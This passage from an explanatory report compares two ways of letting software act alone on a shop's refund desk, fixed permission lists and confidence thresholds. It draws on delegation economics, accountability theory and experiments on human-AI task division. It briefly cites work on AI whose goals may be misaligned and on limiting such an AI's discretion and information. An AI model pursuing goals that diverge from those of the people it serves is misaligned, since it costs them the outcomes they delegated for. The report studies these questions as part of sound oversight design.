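One example is an agent that rebooks business trips. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits, it can place a hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It must escalate an international trip, a visa problem or a larger fare increase. An action is within the limits only if the agent understood the task, used permitted evidence, followed a permitted method and had the authority to act. Choosing a cheap, suitable flight under an out-of-date travel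 policy would therefore be outside the limits.

Suppose the refund desk receives 40 small claims a day. At $5 a review, approving each one costs $200 a day, while writing the entry might take Reyes an afternoon. Once the entry is in place, she can no longer catch a bad payment before it goes out and has to rely on the limits and the weekly check.

Armesto and Kolb also define a version for conditions that a system can only estimate. The agent may act if the probability that all the conditions hold is high enough, and more severe actions require a higher probability. This resembles a confidence rule, except that the agent also estimates whether it has permission, so this version makes sense only where records can't settle a condition. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

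### Delegating to an agent who knows more

Approving every act can leave the approver with little control, even though it looks safer than ratifying a rule. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal (the person who delegates) who has studied the options picks the one she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves her better-informed agent's proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse.

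Suppose the clerk must approve every refund but has time to study only 20% of the claims, while the software can assess 90%. The clerk signs every claim, but the software's proposals settle 90% of the 80% he doesn't study, or 72% of the total. Adding more claims to his queue increases that share. A permission list can return some real authority to him by letting the software issue small refunds alone, which leaves him time to study the large ones.

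Aghion and Tirole's "contingent delegation" lets an agent act without approval, but the principal can reverse the action later at a cost. If cancelling a refund costs the shop $15, the clerk should leave a wrong $10 refund alone and cancel a wrong $40 one. This applies to software more directly than their main argument for delegation, which is that an agent works harder to find good options when nobody can overrule it. That argument has little force here because software doesn't reduce its effort when a clerk rejects its proposals.

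Economists have also calculated how much freedom to give a well-informed agent whose aims differ from the principal's. In this problem, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977, the principal can't see the relevant facts and can only choose which decisions the agent may make. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) sets out the standard case, which fits a clerk who decides partial refunds for damaged goods.

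Suppose the fair refund is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The clerk knows the fair amount and the owner doesn't, but he always wants to pay $10 more to avoid arguments. Her loss grows with the square of his error. Her best policy is to let him pay anything up to $90. When the fair amount is below $80, he overpays by $10, which she accepts in order to use his knowledge. Above $80 he pays $90, which is the average fair amount for those claims. If he wanted to overpay by $30, the best cap would fall to $70. If he wanted to overpay by $50, his discretion would be worth nothing to her, and she might as well pay everyone $50.

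Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best permitted set for many more kinds of cases, and showed that an unbroken range like this one is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Ball and Gao found that if the agent has to make an effort to learn the facts, the principal may do better by forbidding the decision the agent would make without learning them. A clerk who hasn't inspected the goods would pay about $60, the average fair amount plus his $10. If the owner bars payments around $60, the clerk has more reason to find out whether the right amount is higher or lower.

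A payment cap limits the damage whether software overpays because it misreads a claim or because it is biased toward generosity, but the owner must know the size of the bias to calculate the best cap. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who doesn't know whether an AI's goals are helpful or harmful, and looks for ways to limit the possible loss by restricting the AI's information and discretion. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows why granting permission task by task is easier to justify than handing over everything. Delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but a capable agent with somewhat different values can still be worth using if it can take on problems that a better-aligned agent can't.

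Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to a person working alongside an AI. When the AI has the final decision, the person's work matters only if the AI fails to find an answer, so a better AI gives the person less reason to try. In the simplest version of the model, a person working alone always finds an answer. Suppose his preferred choices give a shop 90% of the best possible result. If the shop gives the final decision to an AI that finds the best option 80% of the time, the person's chance of finding an answer falls to 20%. The shop's expected result is then 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9), or about 84% of the best possible. The shop would gain from adding the AI only if the AI succeeded more than about 89% of the time.

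This result is purely theoretical and depends on how strongly people's effort responds. If the response is strong, Reyes should give the clerk full charge of the large claims instead of having him back up the software on every claim. Even then, in the model, the clerk puts in somewhat less effort when a good AI is in reserve.

### Weaknesses and their remedies

A permission list treats easy and hard cases of a task alike, but Reyes can gradually correct this using the desk's records. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how often human review of an escalated case changes the outcome or confirms that approval was required. If the clerk approves 198 of 200 well-documented television claims unchanged, Reyes could write a separate entry for them. If the weekly check shows that most wrong payments involve torn receipts, she could add a condition that excludes them. She could also add a minimum confidence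 requirement, which would stop the software from paying some permitted claims without letting it pay any others.

Nobody can list every task in advance. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle, dozens of customers may ask for a replacement, which the software has no permission to send. These requests go to the clerk's queue, and Reyes can write a temporary entry that expires when the recall ends. An unforeseen event within a permitted task is more dangerous. A thief with a batch of genuine receipt numbers could meet every condition in the refund entry, so staff need the power to suspend that entry before anyone works out how to rewrite it.

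Lists also go out of date. If prices rise and the limit stays at $50, more routine claims go to the clerk each year. If the supplier replaces the model, the old results no longer show how well the software works, and the software should return to a lower tier. The review date and the rule about model changes deal with both problems, but only if someone does the work. Bara expects oversight to become harder to justify as AI improves, and Armesto and Kolb warn that detailed specifications can shift work onto reviewers. That is a good reason to make permissions lapse by default. If Reyes then forgets the review, the software loses its unreviewed permission and the clerk gets more claims.

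Many small permitted acts can also add up to harm. A fraudster with 30 customer accounts could collect $50 through each without breaking the per-customer limit, though the desk's daily total would block a thirty-first payment. Totals don't catch every bad combination. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a user who may draft a payment instruction and approve payments, but not both in the same workflow. Similarly, if the refund software could also edit sales records, it could create a false sale and then refund it. The remedy is to ensure that no program able to edit sales can also pay refunds. Reyes has to look for such conflicts whenever she adds an entry, and a list of 20 entries contains 190 pairs. She can't check every longer sequence by hand, so she still needs the daily total to limit the loss from any combination she missed.

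## What does accountability require, and how does each rule meet it?

Dana Reyes's name on the refund entry tells the auditor whom to question after a mistake, but she may still have no useful answer to give. Bovens's definition calls for an actor who explains, a forum that questions and judges, and the possibility of consequences. When a machine has made the decision alone, five tests help to establish whether the shop can meet that standard:

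1. Could someone have foreseen the decision?
2. Can the auditor trace it to a person who authorised it?
3. Can that person explain it?
4. Can the people it affected challenge it?
5. Can the shop correct the fault?

Explanation and challenge come directly from Bovens's definition of accountability. Correction includes redress, which he counted among the possible consequences. Foresight and authorisation are not part of the definition, but without them the auditor has little reason to question Reyes rather than anyone else.

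### One wrong refund under each rule

Suppose Mr. Hobbs returns a pair of $40 headphones that never worked. The software misreads a smudged digit in his receipt number, and the result matches the receipt of a stranger who bought the same headphones that week. The software pays the $40 to her card and tells Hobbs that he has his money. The payment meets every condition in Reyes's entry, since the sale is recent, the shop has not refunded it before and the amount is under $50. The 95% confidence rule would also allow it, because the software reports 97% confidence.

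Reyes could not have foreseen this particular misreading under either rule. With the list, she knew beforehand that the software would decide $40 claims alone, and she could estimate from her weekly checks how often it got them wrong. With the confidence rule, she could expect no more than about 5% of the payments to be wrong, if the software's estimates were accurate. But she couldn't have predicted whether the software would decide Hobbs's claim alone, because a darker smudge might have sent it to the clerk.

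The auditor can trace the payment to Reyes in both cases, provided the shop recorded who approved the entry or set the threshold. The trail is less clear if the supplier has just retrained the model. A claim like Hobbs's might have scored 93% last week and gone to the clerk, then scored 97% this week. Reyes authorised the threshold but didn't choose that change, and the supplier's engineers, who caused it, had no authority over the shop's refunds. The shop still can't blame the software. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 Canadian tribunal ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

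Reyes has to explain why the software decided the claim alone and why it decided wrongly. Under the permission list, she can say that mistakes under $50 cost little and that the clerk rechecks a sample. Under the confidence rule, she can say that the software reported 97% confidence when she required 95%. Neither answer explains the mistake, so she also needs a record of the number the software read and the sale it matched.

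Hobbs has a better chance of challenging the decision under the list. If the shop publishes the conditions, he can point out that refunds must go to the card used for the purchase, and that his card received nothing. The confidence rule requires only that the software be at least 95% confident, which it was, and Hobbs cannot show that the figure should have been lower. Under either rule, he can dispute the outcome only if the shop gives him someone to complain to who has the authority to pay him.

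Repaying Hobbs takes the same work in both shops. Under the list, Reyes can prevent a repeat by also requiring the card number on the receipt to match the sale. She can make that change the same day, and she knows which claims it will affect. Under the confidence rule, a 98% threshold would have stopped this payment, but it would also send many good claims to the clerk and still let through a misreading that the software rated at 99%. The supplier could retrain the model on smudged receipts, which might fix more errors than one new condition would, but Reyes would then have to test whether the retraining had changed anything else.

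### Readable rules and the responsibility gap

The list does better on several of these tests because a person chose what the machine may do and wrote it down in words others can read. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave a theoretical reason why such choices matter, starting from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because users have no reason to expect that.

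This division can fail when a machine learns while it runs. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The building's operator couldn't have predicted it either. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and he called this the responsibility gap.

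A permission list restores part of what a manual provided, because it fixes which kinds of claims the software may settle. Under a confidence rule, learning can change both which claims the software settles and how well it settles them. Matthias similarly contrasted expert systems, whose written rules people can inspect and correct, with neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer from their behavior. The refund desk combines the two by using a list people can read to limit a model they can't read in the same way.

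But Matthias's conclusion is too strong for the Hobbs case. It depends on the idea that a person must be able to predict a specific behaviour to be responsible for it. Reyes couldn't predict that the software would misread Hobbs's receipt, but she could predict that it would misread some, and she used it anyway. Matthias himself accepted that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. It may still be unfair to blame Reyes for this error, but accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't depend on blame. She can still owe the auditor an explanation of why she accepted the risk and what she did to limit it.

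### How a list can shield its author and expose the clerk

The author of a list can also use it to avoid that explanation. If the auditor asks about the payment and Reyes replies that small refunds were on the list, she has shown that the software followed her rule but not that the rule was a good one. The auditor should ask why she chose $50, whether the weekly checks had already found misread receipts, and why she kept the entry if they had. If she copied the entry from the supplier's template, she may have no answer.

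The entry has a line for its owner but none for her reasons. Reyes should add one before she approves it. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on accountability, which found that people reason more carefully and self-critically when they know before deciding that they will have to answer for the decision. People who are asked to answer for a decision only after they know its result tend to defend the decision.

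A list can also be too coarse to explain a single case. Reyes's entry requires the shop to keep the claim, the amount and the result of each check. For Hobbs's refund, that record would show a valid sale, a permitted amount and no failed checks. An auditor who looked only at the check results would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

The clerk may then take the blame. He rechecks one payment in five, so he had an 80% chance of never seeing this one, and even if he did see it, the money had probably already gone. But the records describe him as the person who checks refunds, and an angry customer or a hurried manager may assume he is responsible for all of them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the title term for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. She developed the idea from several well-known accidents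 and the press coverage of them. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

In research on automation, David Woods, and later Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, described a related mismatch between authority and responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain it as a double bind, in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to control the processes that lead to the outcome. The clerk is in that position if he must prevent wrong refunds but can't stop a payment. Reyes's entry partly avoids this by letting any member of staff suspend payments. That power didn't help the clerk in Hobbs's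 case, because he had no sign that a payment had gone astray.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found the same mismatch in interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors received suggestions from AI and made the final decisions themselves. The bankers had to explain loan decisions to customers, although an automated system had the authority to approve or refuse the loans. The interviews show what accountability without authority looks like in ordinary work, though 16 are too few to show how common it is. A clerk who has to tell Hobbs why the software paid someone else is in much the same position as the bankers.

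A confidence rule can put the clerk in a moral crumple zone too. On the morning when a new receipt layout sends him 600 claims, he may approve most of them after a glance, and his name will be on every mistake. A statute that requires a human decider doesn't prevent this by itself. Li and colleagues argue that whoever signs off needs adequate evidence, time and powers. For the clerk, that means seeing the receipt and the matching sale, having few enough claims to read them, and being able to refuse payment.

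### Auditing a confidence rule

Defenders of confidence rules can fairly reply that a person chose the threshold too. Reyes set it at 95% on a particular date, and the auditor can ask her why. The software can log its confidence, the threshold and the model version for every claim, and the auditor can estimate the error rate from the clerk's random checks. With these records, an auditor can test the rule more precisely than they could test many permission lists.

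At 97% confidence, the expected loss on Hobbs's $40 refund was $1.20, compared with $5 for a review. Reyes can use those figures to explain why she left this claim to the software. With the list, she can give a reason only for small claims in general. The auditor can test her explanation on a sample of payments that the software also rated at about 97%. If many more than 3% are wrong, the software was overconfident, and Reyes has to explain why her own checks didn't reveal it. She may find it harder to justify setting the list's limit at $50 rather than $60, unless she also based it on costs and error rates.

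This defence depends on records that a shop might not keep. If the supplier has replaced the model and deleted the old version, the auditor can't rerun Hobbs's claim to find out what affected its score. If Reyes left the threshold at the supplier's default, she is in no better position than a manager who copied a list from a template. Even complete records would be of little use to Hobbs. He could learn from them that 3% of such payments go wrong, but that wouldn't help him show that his was one of them.

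The confidence rule can therefore support accountability to an expert auditor, who can collect samples and compare confidence scores with results. A permission list is easier for an outsider to use.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what kind of control a person needs to be responsible for a machine's actions. Much of this work concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on British weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, which it calls tracking and tracing. It rejects the idea that a person's presence is enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

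Under the tracking condition, a system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. It must also respond correctly if those facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, rather than on the animals themselves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

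At the refund desk, the reason that matters is that Hobbs should get the money he is owed. A $50 limit doesn't respond to that reason, because it treats a clear receipt and a smudged one alike. A confidence rule could do better if the software's confidence fell when a digit was hard to read. Reyes can test this by smudging copies of clear receipts and checking whether the confidence falls. If it stays at 97%, as it did for Hobbs, the software isn't responding to how legible the receipt is. She would have to repeat the test after every retraining.

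The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in control at the moment of the mistake. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

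A short list makes this condition easier for Reyes to meet, because she can read the whole entry and work out the largest loss it allows. She still has to learn that the software sometimes misreads receipts. With a confidence rule, she also needs to know how the supplier measured the software's accuracy and whether she can trust its 97%. If only an engineer at the supplier understands the confidence score, and only Reyes understands that customers will hold her responsible, neither of them meets the condition alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check a system, so a supplier who withheld its accuracy records would fail in that duty.

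The two conditions favour different rules, because a confidence rule could respond more closely to the details of a claim, while a list is easier for its author to understand. Neither condition guarantees a good result, since people can have meaningful control of a system and still use it for bad ends, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility

Douer and Meyer tried to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. They call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties that come with a job. The clerk's role may make him responsible for every refund even if he has almost no influence on who gets paid.

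Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If a decision *Z* has possible outcomes *z* with probabilities *p*(*z*), its entropy is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

An even choice between paying and refusing has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* stand for everything the automation has measured, inferred and selected. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about the final decision that remains once *Y* is known. Douer and Meyer define the person's responsibility as

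Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The result is 0 if the automation completely determines the decision, and 1 if the decision is independent of the automation.

Suppose the software only makes recommendations, half of them to pay and half to refuse, and the clerk takes every final decision. He follows 90% of the recommendations of each kind. Half of the final decisions are then to pay, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

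*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

which gives the clerk a responsibility of 0.47. If he follows 99% of the recommendations, the figure falls to 0.08, although he still has the last word on every claim. Douer and Meyer reached a similar conclusion from a model of an autonomous weapon with a human operator. They found that the person's share is often low even when the person has major functions, and they argue that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading for that reason.

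The measure doesn't help in choosing between a list and a confidence rule. Suppose the software settles 80% of claims alone, the clerk decides the other 20% entirely on his own evidence, and each pays half of the claims they handle. The clerk's responsibility for the desk's decisions is 0.2, whether the shop selects his 20% by price or by confidence. The calculation leaves out Reyes, the person the auditor most needs to question, because her limit or threshold counts as part of the automation.

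The formula also doesn't measure the quality of a person's judgement. A clerk who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every claim would score 1, the maximum. The model assumes that the whole system's behaviour is stable over time, but retraining the software or replacing the clerk would change it. A follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), offers a proof of concept and leaves more complex kinds of automation to later work. The measure is most useful as a warning. If the clerk scores 0.08, the shop shouldn't present his signature as proof that a person decided.

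### Experiments and surveys on felt responsibility

People's own sense of responsibility also depends on how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on their group, they could choose from all six actions, four, two or one, and a simulated AI blocked the rest as unsafe. In the last situation the drone crashed whatever the participant did, and everyone then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

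Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking their answers, gave a test statistic of *H* = 98.87 (*p* < 0.001). The number of available actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings, a large effect. Ratings did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Two real options seem to have been enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility, at least in a simulation with inexperienced participants and no real consequences.

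The restriction improved people's decisions only when it left them with one available action. Those with two did no better than those with six. People with one action could still reject it, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, or about 3%. Faas and colleagues regard this as a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A clerk who can only approve the software's proposal or leave a customer waiting has a similar choice.

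The results on the AI's responsibility are less clear. The abstract reports no change between conditions, but the detailed results include a significant difference (*H* = 11.35, *p* < 0.01), mainly between one action and six. This difference accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

Choudhuri and colleagues studied how feeling accountable affects people's willingness to delegate. They surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and sorted 1,535 responses by the most autonomy each developer would accept. In 74% of the responses, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect.

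The analysis separated the step from AI suggesting work to AI producing it for a developer's required approval from the step where AI decides by default and approval becomes optional. An increase of one standard deviation in felt accountability was associated with 18% lower odds of letting AI produce the work (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). The survey found no clear association between felt accountability and letting AI decide (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.76 to 1.09). One developer explained that approving code "puts my name on it".

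Accountability may affect both of these steps, since the two intervals overlap heavily and the result for letting AI decide is compatible with a similar reduction in the odds. The survey recorded the preferences of developers at one company at a single point in time, so it can't show that accountability caused their caution. Willingness to let AI decide was more clearly associated with other factors. It was lower on tasks developers identified with (odds ratio 0.78) and higher on demanding tasks (1.20). The result for demanding tasks is a concern for accountability because it suggests that people may give up the final decision when they are too busy to make it carefully.

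Choudhuri and colleagues also warn that a fixed list of tasks to withhold from AI is brittle, because what people accept AI doing can change as the tools and their own experience change. Permission lists have the same weakness, though Reyes's review date gives her a regular occasion to revise hers deliberately.

Neither study compares a permission list with a confidence rule. Faas and colleagues varied the choices open to a person, and Choudhuri and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers would accept. A direct test could give auditors the same wrong refund with either Reyes's entry or the software's confidence log, and measure how well they identified what had gone wrong and who should answer for it.

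## Do people work better when the division of tasks is fixed or changing?

Both rules leave some of the work to a person, and how well that person does it depends partly on who decides which work they get. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have compared four arrangements. Under fixed allocation, each task stays with the person or the machine. Under adaptable automation, the person can change the division during the work, and under adaptive automation, the machine changes it. In the fourth arrangement, the machine only gives advice, which the person may refuse. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists time and the operator's performance or state among the possible triggers for an adaptive change.

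At the refund desk, Reyes's $50 list is a fixed allocation until she edits it. It would become adaptable if the clerk could raise the limit to $80 on a busy afternoon, and adaptive if the software raised the limit itself when his queue grew. A confidence rule is also adaptive, because who handles each claim depends on the software's estimate. But that estimate is about the claim, whereas experiments on adaptive automation usually change the division of work when the operator seems to need help or when something goes wrong. These experiments are good evidence about how people cope with a changing division of work, but only indirect evidence about confidence rules.

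The argument for changing the division of tasks is that no single setting suits the whole job. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (2022) compared settings for how strongly a simulated car responds to the steering wheel. The high setting took more effort and made lane-keeping worse on straight roads, while the low setting did worse in curves.

### Changing the division during the work

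Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, used a simulated control task to study how much a computer should do and whether its share should vary over time. Johnson (2025) reports in *Teaming With Technology* that the amount of automation had the largest effect on how much work people completed, but that periods of adaptive automation improved their performance on a separate monitoring task.

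The same experiment measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around the task. Researchers can test this by freezing a simulation at random moments, blanking the screens and asking the operator what was happening. Operators were more aware of the situation when the computer helped them make decisions than when it took over monitoring or carrying out actions.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a series of US Air Force experiments in which one person supervised several simulated drones. In an adaptive version, the software took over more of the image analysis when the operator's performance on five kinds of task fell, and handed work back when it recovered. People did better on the image analysis and on other tasks with the adaptive version than with a fixed level of automation. They also preferred it and felt it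 reduced their workload.

It isn't clear that responding to performance produced the gain. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, suspected that any change might make people more alert, so they compared changes triggered by performance with changes made on a timer. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups, though with 24 participants the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

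Another experiment in the series let people choose the level of automation. They were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes than under the adaptive version, but slightly slower at analysing images, probably because managing the automation takes time. The most extraverted people tended to choose a level at which the software acted unless they vetoed it (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), while less extraverted people chose one at which it waited for their consent (level 5). An auditor investigating a mistake would therefore need a record of the level the operator had selected at the time, as well as the levels the organisation allowed.

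Switching between levels of automation can also slow people down. When the drone operators assigned tasks and then planned routes, they finished both jobs faster if the two had similar levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun attribute some of the trouble with mixed levels to mode errors, in which people act on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. A permission list with a different level for every task could cause such errors, and so could a confidence rule under which the machine pays one claim and only proposes an answer to the next, but the clerk can at least learn the list because it is stable.

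In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, summarised by Johnson, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated, highly automated process plant and then ran it for four hours, partly under the stress of loud noise. The software changed the level of automation in response to events for one group and in response to performance for another. The third group changed the level themselves. No group performed clearly better than the others. People who controlled the level managed the plant more actively and felt more confident, whereas changing it in response to performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. A larger gaming experiment, with 881 participants, compared letting the system allocate tasks, letting people allocate them, and letting people decide with the system's advice. The best arrangement depended on how uncertain the task was and how expert the players were.

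Johnson pooled 35 studies published since 2000 that compared a changing division of tasks with a fixed one or with manual work. The effect sizes below are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the changing division, so the figure for workload represents a reduction.

| Outcome | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
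| Safety and situation awareness | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others; no exact figures |

A *g* of 0.35 would put the average person with a changing division at about the 64th percentile of those without one. The figures are approximate, and they combine adaptive with adaptable systems, so they can't show who should control the changes. They also compare changing divisions with manual work as well as with fixed automation, so some of the benefit may come from having any help at all. Johnson found the strongest gains when the operator's state, such as measured workload, triggered the changes, and the smallest and least consistent gains when performance did.

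A trigger of that kind needs a reliable measure of the person's state. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, points out that the same bodily signals can reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor. He cites an earlier comparison in which triggers based on heart rate moved work between person and machine more often than triggers based on performance, though the benefits varied by task. His proposed design therefore separates three things: a forecast that the operator is about to struggle, evidence that stepping in would help, and authority to step in. The argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, but it applies equally to a machine's confidence in its own answers.

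The evidence supports some flexibility, mainly because it reduces workload, but it doesn't favour letting the machine control the division. Adaptable automation helps with accountability because a person made each change and can explain it, but that person has to make the changes at the busiest moments.

### Who should delegate to whom

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) report the experiment with people that comes closest to testing a confidence rule. They found that people and an AI together could beat the AI alone, but only if the AI decided which cases to hand over. Their 2019 working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, gives the details.

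The task was to choose the right label from ten options for each of 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. The AI was an image classifier, GoogLeNet Inception v3. The researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 5 cents for each correct label on top of a flat fee. One group worked alone. People in another group could hand any image to the AI after looking at it. They knew how accurate the AI was overall but did not see its answer.

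| Arrangement | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so the option to delegate may not have helped people. The AI gained ten points. Even choosing between the person's and the AI's answers with perfect hindsight would have reached only about 90%.

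Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87% after the experiment. The 146 people in that group labelled all 100 images themselves. The researchers then used the AI's answer wherever its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the person's answer everywhere else. This is the learning-to-defer rule with the cost of a review set to zero. If people are wrong 28.3% of the time, the AI should act alone when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − 0.283, or 71.7%. A shop that pays its clerk to review cases would set a lower threshold and send him fewer of them.

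Accuracy stayed above 84% for any threshold from 65% to 81%, so the result didn't depend on choosing exactly the right one. It didn't depend on finding talented people either, since only three of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI alone.

The AI delegated well because its confidence was informative. Its confidence averaged 76.9% across the 100 images, and it got 77 right. People's certainty was informative overall, but not on hard images. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. When they kept an image, they were right 87% of the time if they had given it a 4 and 43% if they had given it a 1. But on the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, certainty had no significant relation to how hard the image was. Fügener and colleagues call the ability people lacked on these images metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what one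 knows.

The researchers also tested two other explanations. One was that people didn't know a good strategy, so the researchers told one group to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain. The other was that people knew the strategy but disliked relying on a machine, so for another group the computer delegated those images automatically. The share of images delegated rose from 13% to about 34% in both groups, which suggests that people were willing to use the AI. Yet accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation, no better than letting the AI label everything. In a later experiment with 289 people, showing the correct answer after every image did not significantly change accuracy or how much they delegated.

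Another test gave the AI blurrier images than those it was trained on. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, but delegating to people still raised accuracy by nine points at the best threshold. At every threshold below 95%, delegation was more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. This is some reassurance that delegation can help with unfamiliar inputs, though lower resolution is a mild change compared with a new kind of fraud.

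These results strongly support using a machine's confidence to decide who handles a case, but they have important limits. The experiments compared a machine's confidence with people's confidence as the basis for that decision. No group worked under a permission list, with the AI labelling, say, all the vehicles and people labelling all the dogs, so the results can't show whether a confidence rule beats a list. The AI's confidence also matched its accuracy much more closely than that of many language models in recent calibration studies. An overconfident AI would have kept images it should have passed to people.

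No one measured accountability either. Participants never had to explain a wrong label to another person, and the only penalty was losing 5 cents. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people lose control when the AI does the delegating, because it determines when their help is needed. They suggest that people might enjoy being spared the dull cases, but they didn't test this. The 87% figure comes from people who worked through easy and hard images in random order, so their accuracy on the hard ones may not match that of someone who sees only hard images all day.

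On average, combining people with AI has not produced gains like these. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and compared each combination with the better of the person and the AI working alone. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) reports that the combinations did worse overall (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07) and worse still on decision tasks (*g* = −0.27, 95% CI −0.44 to −0.10). Tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

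Relative ability made an even larger difference. Combining people and AI helped when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66) and hurt when the AI was better (−0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). The second result matches Fügener's experiment, in which people who delegated to the AI finished at 74%, while the AI alone could reach 77%. The AI that delegated to people is an exception, which suggests that how a team divides its cases can matter as much as the ability of its members.

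Johnson's later and more favourable figures don't overturn this finding, because they compare changing divisions of tasks with fixed or manual ones, not with whichever of the person or the machine does better alone. The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are also older than today's models. If the pattern still holds, then as models improve, adding a person will reduce accuracy on more decisions, at least when that person can overrule the machine without knowing when to. In response, Afroogh and colleagues propose that organisations assign the AI's role by risk and complexity. The AI would work alone on simple, low-risk tasks, while people would lead on complex, high-risk ones with the AI as a critic. This is close to a permission list, but they have not tested the proposal as a whole.

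### The work left for people

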